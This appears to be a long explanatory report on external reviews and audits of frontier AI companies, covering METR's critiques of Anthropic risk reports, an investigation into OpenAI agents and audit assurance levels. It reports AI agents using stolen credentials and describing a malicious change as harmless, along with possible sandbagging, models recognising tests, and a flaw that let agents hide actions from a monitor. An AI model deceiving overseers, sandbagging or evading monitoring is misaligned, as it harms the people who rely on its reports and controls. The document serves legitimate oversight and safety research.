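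METR agreed that the risk was low but found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely evidence, since a capable agent can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that sandbagging would have little strategic use, because a model that seemed weak would get fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a model might benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

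Anthropic's policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company has said it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external reviews, which does not commit it to seeking them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in general, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. The table below summarises its main claims. The last column shows how each claim could fail, based partly on limitations Anthropic lists.

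| Question | Anthropic's claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Could the models do serious harm unnoticed? | They are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | The models hide their abilities, or abilities jump suddenly with scale |
| Could misalignment that Anthropic knows about cause serious harm? | The expected harm is low | Anthropic has underestimated how bad or how common it is |
| Could the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed? | This is very unlikely | The models recognise tests and behave well in them |
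| Could they have severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts? | The expected harm is low | The tests never create the contexts that matter |
| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | Likely for known or context-dependent misalignment; somewhat likely for unknown pervasive misalignment | The monitors have gaps |
| Has Anthropic considered the right threats? | Its threat modelling is sufficient | The harm comes by a route nobody listed |

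The wording shows where the argument is weakest. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, so it needs good evidence that its models don't have it. Anthropic points to its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. These lines of evidence are separate only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. For instance, if a model recognised the tests behind two of them, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

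### The staff survey in the February report

Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on whether its models could automate research. The worry is that a company whose AI can do AI research might develop more dangerous systems faster than it can make them safe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, since Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests of this ability had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

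METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The key question in a survey of 16 Anthropic employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 could have chosen even if they put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

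Some of the survey's wording also nudged employees towards low answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer to the key question. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only on the worrying answers can lower the result even without pressure, just as rereading only an agent's failed runs can raise its score. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic in its original review for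 counting this as a no.

Even a larger survey with better questions might have been unreliable. METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity, which left it sceptical that people can judge this effect well. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time using a model could estimate the most that model might achieve with better elicitation.

A more basic flaw in the reasoning was that Anthropic treated full automation as the danger point, when AI could speed up research dramatically well before then. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might still become much faster. A survey about whether AI could replace researchers couldn't rule out that possibility, however well it was done.

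METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

METR calls a problem "critical" only if it leads METR to disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR did not disagree with that conclusion, so this review contains no critical problems. A reader who looked only for that label would miss that METR considered the evidence inadequate. It helps to ask separately whether the reviewer accepts the company's conclusion and whether the reviewer accepts the company's reasons for it.

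Companies often correct a report while it is being reviewed, which improves the report but can hide how good the first version was. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9. In May 2026, METR published one review of Anthropic's report as it stood and another that anticipated the company's corrections. Publishing both is better because readers can see what the company got wrong before an outsider checked.

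METR began its review on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the findings didn't apply.

### When the risk is low because the models are limited

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October.

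In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

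A conclusion that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited won't stay true for long, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The next model could be riskier even if the company's training and monitoring were just as good. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and METR already has difficulty with measurements above 16 hours.

An inadequate argument that risk is low can do harm even when its conclusion is true, because people also rely on these reports to learn when the risk stops being low. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The argument may have done no harm in the case of the July models, since their risk was low anyway.

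Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next model's risk is high. If a method wrongly reports "low" for 5% of high-risk models and correctly reports it for 95% of low-risk ones, a "low" result would reduce that chance to about 1%. If the method instead wrongly reported "low" for 60% of high-risk models, the same result would reduce the chance only to about 14%.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and started before the company promised outsiders deeper access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

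### The November review and its redactions

METR had much more information when it returned to the subject of automated research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information.

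METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but adds that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

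METR could check the public report because it had access to the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had also written privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

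Staff opinion was again unreliable, this time apparently in the other direction. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

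METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap.

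The redactions to the 2025 pilot had caused much less trouble than the evidence missing in November, which was central to the findings. The pilot's redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in place. METR checked their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements.

McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not limiting it to a single reviewer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts could read the same material in confidence and publish only whether they agreed.

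### Assessing four companies

Reviewers who wait for a company's risk report have to start from the company's choice of threats and evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR itself assessed whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

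METR assessed companies instead of individual models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated regularly rather than for each new release. This suits risks from internal use, which depend partly on a company's monitoring and can arise long before a model is released, or even if it never is. For example, Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release.

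Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- *Means* covers the harmful actions the agents were able to take. Among other evidence, METR used eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
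- *Motive* covers whether they might attempt such actions. METR compared past incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how deceptive it had been.
- *Opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would hold up well against serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

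METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help to a buyer choosing between them.

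The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. The pressures METR describes mostly favour the companies, so its unfavourable finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment is more credible. The absence of a particular criticism is much weaker evidence that a company has nothing to hide.

### The investigation inside OpenAI

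In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research staff instead tried to work out what the company's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because of gaps in the data behind earlier drafts.

They could read the agents' transcripts and reasoning, which revealed things an outsider could not have learned from watching the network traffic. For example, the agents shared a message board and rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. One agent recognised that another's actions were malicious and refused to take part.

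The investigation had large gaps, however. It covered activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents were also active before and after those dates. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't recreate the situation, change one condition and see whether the model behaved differently, which would have been the best way to learn why it acted as it did.

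The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which METR estimated would have cost about $400,000 at list prices. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work, although it had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either did this on purpose. But such errors are a serious weakness in an investigation that relies on AI summaries, because the investigators may never read the original transcript.

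Critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had set the scope, could redact the report, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back after another incident. Some wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have. Others credited OpenAI for the extra visits and thought it might have restricted the model to protect research secrets.

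The critics are right about the label, because although the investigators did their own analysis, OpenAI controlled what they could analyse and publish. The report is still better evidence than an account from OpenAI alone, particularly on what the agents did that week. It's weak evidence on whether similar behaviour was happening elsewhere in the company, a question the investigators weren't there to answer.

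Outsiders have also tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI directly, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Reviewing the method or repeating the test

In most of these cases, the reviewers accepted many of the company's measurements and asked what conclusions they supported. METR's 2025 methodology review of OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach.

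A reviewer who sees the plan early can get the company to fix a poor experiment before it spends the money, while someone who repeats the experiment afterwards can only report that it was poor. Review also needs far less computing power, so more people can do it. Repeating an experiment also doesn't correct a bad design. For example, if METR had given Anthropic's survey to another 16 employees, "<50%" would still have been the lowest answer they could give.

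Reviewers can reliably catch mistakes in how the company carried out the work only by repeating it or checking the raw files. If a fault in the training code had stopped gpt-oss from learning from most of the dangerous data, the model would have scored low, and OpenAI's description of its method would have looked just as sensible. A reviewer might suspect a fault if the score barely changed during training, but would need the logs to be sure.

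The two approaches work best together. Reviewers can approve the design first, then rerun a few of the measurements that take fewer resources. If the new results match the company's figures, its results from measurements that take more resources become somewhat more believable, especially if the company didn't know in advance which measurements the reviewers would pick.

### What a reviewer can't see

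Reviewers are good at finding conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, as METR did with the survey. They can also point out evidence missing from the report. With access to private material, they can check whether the public version gives a fair impression.

Preparing for a review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set it had missed in July, when it found the three hacking incidents. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

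A review can't take into account incidents that the company hasn't found yet. In March, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report came out during that period and included sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR didn't review those sections. A reviewer who read only a description of the filters would have had little reason to suspect that some conversations bypassed them.

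METR has tried to reduce this problem with what it calls an assurance checklist. Early in its 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions the argument depended on and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR couldn't publish the answers. Such questions make it harder for a company to leave out something awkward, since it would have to give a false answer rather than stay silent. They don't help when the company is wrong about its own systems. To find the missing filters, someone would have had to compare the company's description with its logs.

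## Auditing a company against a standard

Auditors routinely compare a company's statements about its safeguards with its logs. An auditor who had checked even a handful of Anthropic's contractor chats would probably have noticed that the filters were missing.

Auditors start from *criteria*, a written list of what the company must do or what must be true. Testers, by contrast, choose what to measure, and reviewers usually start from the argument a company gives them. Auditors check the company's statements against its systems and records, and they examine the organisation as well as its products. They then sign a conclusion that an insurer or a customer can rely on without seeing the evidence.

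The company and its auditors should agree on the criteria before the audit begins. Suppose the auditors find that the company monitored 97% of its agents' sessions. If the criterion was 99%, the company has failed. If nobody had set a figure, the company could argue that 97% is very good, and an auditor who wanted to stay on friendly terms might agree.

### How an audit runs

#### Scope and criteria

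The contract states which parts of the company and which risks the auditors will examine. Brundage and colleagues propose covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. When they compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered all of them except those that didn't involve general-purpose AI or did little harm.

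Criteria can come from laws, technical standards, common industry practice or the company's own policies. Auditors have to turn each one into something they can check. For example, they can check whether "a person reviews every high-severity alert within 24 hours", but "we take monitoring seriously" is too vague to check.

Auditors also need the freedom to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Otherwise a company can formally keep its promises while the audit misses its worst problem because the contract doesn't cover it.

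#### Access

Besides the models, auditors may ask for records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of board meetings, incident reports and approval emails. They may also ask managers for *written representations*, which are signed statements that certain facts are true. In a *walkthrough*, they follow one piece of work, such as the release of a new model, from start to finish and see who did what.

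Much of this material is secret, so auditors may work on the company's premises and divide the material so that no one person sees everything. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, rather than leave the matter out.

#### Evidence from systems, records and people

Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own, and auditors learn most where the sources disagree. A signed release checklist shows that someone signed it, but not that the checks were done. A log can show that a monitor started two days after launch, but not why. An engineer may be able to explain the delay, or may misremember it.

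Some problems appear only in a long series of records. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research for outsiders to review every correction a developer makes during training. If a model's written reasoning looks alarming, the developer might respond by training the model on better-looking examples. Doing this once may be reasonable, and an auditor who looked at any one correction would find nothing wrong. But after many rounds, the developer may have taught the model to hide its reasoning without ever deciding to.

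#### Independent tests

Auditors should run their own tests but, like outside testers, they have to keep their questions secret from the company, while the company wants to keep its model weights secret from them.

In August 2026 AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, tried a way around this with Google. The test ran in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions went in. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI couldn't see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

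The method still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the proof that the enclave was running what both sides had agreed on. The model was also small enough to fit on one chip. But MINT Lab reports that encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which should take less time once companies have done them before.

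#### Corrections and the report

The company then reads a draft and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditors missed. The auditors should record each objection and how they responded, so that readers can tell whether a change corrected a mistake or softened a conclusion.

In the final report, the auditors should state the scope, the level of assurance, their conclusions and reasoning, and what the company should fix. They should also list what they left out and why. For example, if they did not examine internal research models, that omission means something quite different if the company refused access than if the auditors ran out of time.

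The board normally gets the full report and the public gets a summary, which the auditors should confirm is fair. Illinois's new audit law requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report as well as a summary within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The lead auditor must also sign the report.

### Right about one system, wrong about the company

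An abstraction error can happen even when every test was sound. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of it:

- In *portfolio blindness*, auditors examine the best-known product and overlook research models, previews for partners or internal tools with broader permissions.
- In *configuration drift*, the auditors test one setup and customers get another. The model may be identical, but a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests can change what the system does.
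- In *non-compositional* safety, safe parts add up to an unsafe whole. For example, one tool that reads email and another that sends files may each pass a test, but together they let a hidden instruction in an email send a file to a stranger.
- In a *boundary mismatch*, the company guards its public product well and its stored weights or training code badly. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

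Suppose auditors give a clean report to a company's chat product, which handles 90% of all conversations with the company's models. If the other 10% includes the agents that edit the training code, most of the risk of sabotage may lie in the part the auditors didn't examine.

Auditors can start by listing everything the company runs and ranking each item by how much damage it could do. Brundage and colleagues also want them to examine hardware and governance. A secret training run would use many chips, so it should leave a gap in the computing records. Knowing who wrote a document, and what pressure they were under, helps auditors decide how much to trust it.

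When a whole-company audit spreads a fixed budget over 40 systems, the auditors can examine each one only briefly. A narrow audit is legitimate as long as its conclusion covers only what was audited. The auditors, or more often the company's marketing department, make the abstraction error when they apply that conclusion to the rest of the company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how well the company did. Auditors could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

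| Level | Scope | Access | Duration and rough cost | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, and the company's decisions about it | Several versions through an interface, with filters on and off; written reasoning; a few internal documents and signed statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2: moderate | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across several departments | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
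| 3: high | Everything the company does | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Everything, on the assumption that the company will cheat if it can | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

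The costs are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

At level 1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They can't tell whether staff follow the documents. In some other industries, this much work would not count as an audit.

At level 2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and written rules that the company doesn't follow. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give.

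The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, when auditors begin looking for deception as well as mistakes. In a conversation with Lawfare, Brundage discussed what he calls the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. A level 2 auditor would probably miss a well-planned deception of that kind. At level 3, auditors should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for situations where even a small chance of cheating is unacceptable, such as a treaty between the US and China.

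#### Why practice had reached only level 1

Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as the public, and even the best had only a few weeks. The deepest pilots they knew of gave evaluators interface access, written reasoning, model versions without refusals, a few documents and a single staff interview. Hardly anyone had examined how a company made decisions. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all leading AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

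External evaluators went further in 2026. METR's autumn study of research at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, which closely resembles level 2. But the study covered only one subject, and METR was estimating a quantity rather than checking the company against criteria.

Levels 3 and 4 are much harder because auditors have to know that nothing important is missing. They can't rely on the documents a company provides, because it may have withheld others, and an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a memory stick. Auditors would need to account for nearly all the company's computing power and notice important changes as they happen. They would also have to avoid becoming a security risk themselves.

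Some of the tools are still experimental. A company could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, for instance, to prove a statement about a model without revealing anything else about it, but the calculations are too slow for practical use at scale. An older method is to station inspectors on site, as US regulators do inside large banks and nuclear plants. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* describes a similar plan for evaluators at Anthropic to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

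In January, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. That now looks optimistic, because a level 3 auditor could speak to anyone relevant, and under the agreements OpenAI signed in November, the company still decides which staff Apollo can freely interview.

### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a company whose AI agents run about a million sessions a week states, "We monitor every internal agent." The auditors and the company first have to agree on what this means. They settle on a version the auditors can check: an automated monitor receives every action taken by every AI agent on the company's systems, and a person reviews each serious alert within a day.

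#### Level 1

The auditors read the monitoring policy, interview the person responsible and get a signed statement that the policy covers all agents. They then start an agent in the one system they are auditing and confirm that its actions appear in the monitor.

Auditors can conclude that the company's policy exists and that its monitoring worked when they tried it. For systems they didn't test, they have to rely on what the company tells them.

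#### Level 2

The auditors now check a random sample of past sessions. They must draw the sample from a separate list, such as the computing system's record of every job it ran, because the monitor's own records include only sessions that were monitored.

If all 300 sessions in the sample also appear in the monitor's records, the share of unmonitored sessions is probably below 1%. At a million sessions a week, almost 10,000 could still be unmonitored. To lower that limit to 100 a week, the auditors would need to check about 30,000 sessions and find none missing. A program could do this easily if both sets of records use the same session numbers.

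A sample of past sessions can't reveal a weakness that no agent has used yet, so the auditors also have to attack the monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

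OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. An auditor would have to repeat the attack on the patched version before saying that the monitoring works today.

#### Level 3

The list of jobs may be incomplete. For example, a research team might run agents on a separate cluster that doesn't report to the main system. The auditors therefore compare the list with the company's total computing capacity.

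Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, and its records account for 98% of their use. The missing 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all the time, which could support many agents. The auditors keep investigating until they can explain the difference or show that it is too small to matter. They also set up an automatic alert for any agent that starts without a monitor, because their check doesn't cover clusters built afterward.

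#### Level 4

At this stage, the auditors assume the company may be falsifying its records. The auditors need chips that produce a signed record of the computations they run, and they take some chips apart to look for tampering. They visit data centres at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. A second team, with no ties to the first, checks the claim separately.

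Even then, the auditors would have shown only that the monitor receives every action, and it might still miss most of the dangerous ones. The company would need to make a separate claim about how many dangerous actions the monitor catches, and the auditors would have to test that claim by planting misbehaviour.

### When findings expire

An AI company may alter its models, filters and tools every week, so its auditor is assessing something that can still change, unlike a financial auditor signing off last year's accounts.

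Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that the company changes something an audit's conclusion depends on. If the audit takes two months and the report takes another month, the report appears about 12 weeks after the first tests. The chance that nothing relevant has changed by then is 0.9¹², or 28%. After a year, it is less than 1%. The finding may still be true after a change, but nobody has checked it under the new conditions.

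Different findings age at different rates, so Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the checks to how fast things change:

| What the auditors examine | When to check it again |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, plans for handling incidents | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Each time one happens |
| Filters, settings, the behaviour of the live system | Continuously, with automatic alerts |

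Auditors should also list the conditions under which each finding holds. For the monitoring claim, they might write, "Valid while version 4 of the monitor is in use and all agents start through the standard launcher, and for no more than six months." If the company installs version 5, the finding lapses until someone checks it again. A customer who reads the report in month five can ask whether the conditions still hold.

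It is hard to decide which changes should cancel an audit finding. If every small adjustment does, the company will never have a valid finding, and staff may put off useful security fixes to keep the certificate valid. If only major releases do, a company could weaken its filters a little each week without triggering a review. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors haven't agreed on any.

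Outsiders can't always detect when a company changes its AI system. Some new tools are designed to identify a model from the pattern of its answers, which could show that a company has swapped it for another. Few studies have tested whether these tools reliably detect a changed filter or new hidden instructions. For now, auditors depend partly on companies to report their own changes.

### The objection that there is nothing to audit against

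An audit needs criteria, but Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for AI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says that the White House pledge AI companies signed in September sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test.

The tests are also weak. Nearly half the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

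An audit could therefore certify that a company followed its procedure without showing that the procedure works. Suppose a company's policy is to test every model for sandbagging before release. The auditors confirm that staff ran the test each time, that the results were good and that the right manager signed the form, so the company gets its certificate. But if the models recognised the test, the certificate provides almost no evidence about whether they hold back.

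Financial auditing is an older profession with far better standards than AI auditing, but US inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for ticking boxes and missing larger problems. Many people also believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors have never promised. An AI safety certificate could easily create the same false confidence, and it might be worse than no certificate if it makes customers less careful.

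Many important claims are matters of fact, so auditors can check them without an agreed definition of safe AI. For example, they can find out whether a company monitors all its agents, released the same version it tested, and had its filters on. Brundage and colleagues treat auditing and standard-setting as separate jobs, so auditors can start with a company's own policies and add outside criteria as they appear.

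Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Column*, argue from history. They point out that an insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted their products were safe. In their account, people first find a way to measure a new technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. They run an AI assurance company, so they stand to benefit if the same happens with AI. Their history also partly supports the objection, because measurement came first, and AI auditors lack ways to measure things such as whether a model has hidden goals.

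I think the reply works for claims about what a company does, but not for claims about whether that is enough. Lawmakers are already arguing over this distinction. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that audits under the Illinois law check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A draft federal bill would have had auditors also judge whether the company's measures were adequate against catastrophic risks. Adequacy is the more useful question, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about it.

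Auditing a company only against its own claims also gives it a reason to claim less. A developer can fail an audit if it promises to monitor every agent, but not if it promises only to "consider appropriate monitoring". To prevent this, someone outside the company has to decide the minimum set of claims. Until then, auditors should word their conclusions as "the company did what it said", and readers should check what the company claimed.

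### Standards and accreditation in late 2026

Existing standards mostly cover how to carry out an audit or run a company, and contain little about how safe an AI system has to be.

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is an international standard for checking anything other than past financial information. It sets out the structure of an assurance engagement and could apply to AI without much change. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, published by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, calls it a good base but not sufficient on its own. The standard lacks the criteria that an AI company would have to meet.

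ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lists what an organisation needs to manage its AI responsibly, such as assigned roles, risk assessments and a process for improvement. Companies can get a certificate for meeting it, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. A certificate shows that a company has a management system and that someone has checked it, but not that a particular model is hard to jailbreak or that its agents behave well.

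AEF-1, the standard Transluce has adopted for its work at OpenAI, requires evaluators to disclose things like who they are, what they could see and what limits the company placed on publication. These disclosures make a report much easier to judge, although a badly designed test could still meet the standard.

MLCommons (2026) runs an assurance programme based on AILuminate, its safety benchmark, and offers the testing as a service to development teams. This is the closest to a common measure of a model's behaviour. But it has the weaknesses of any benchmark, and a good score would not be evidence about the company's security or its internal agents.

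Accreditation of auditors is further behind. The Illinois law calls for work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports, and for auditors with relevant competence. Malackowski and Malackowski note that the law creates no licence, no registry and no board that could discipline a bad auditor. They doubt that anyone is fully ready for the work. The big accounting firms know how to audit and can hire technical experts, but still have to build that expertise into a method that meets auditing and independence standards. The specialist labs have the technical expertise but mostly test models, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit.

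California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

A registry lists auditors but doesn't show customers whether their work is good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body that would inspect audits, repeat some of them and withdraw the credentials of auditors who do poor work. They also propose several levels of qualification for individual auditors, with specialist endorsements in fields such as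 biosecurity.

No such body oversees frontier AI auditors yet, so a firm that receives an audit report on its coding agent has to do some of this checking itself. It can ask whether the auditors examined the agent or only the company's management system, which criteria they used, which of the four levels their work resembles, and what has changed since they finished.

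## Who requires the audit, who chooses the auditor and who pays

Most outside reviews of AI companies have so far been voluntary. Illinois will be the first US state to require an audit, but the companies will still choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement has often produced false reports in other industries.

### What is required, and of whom

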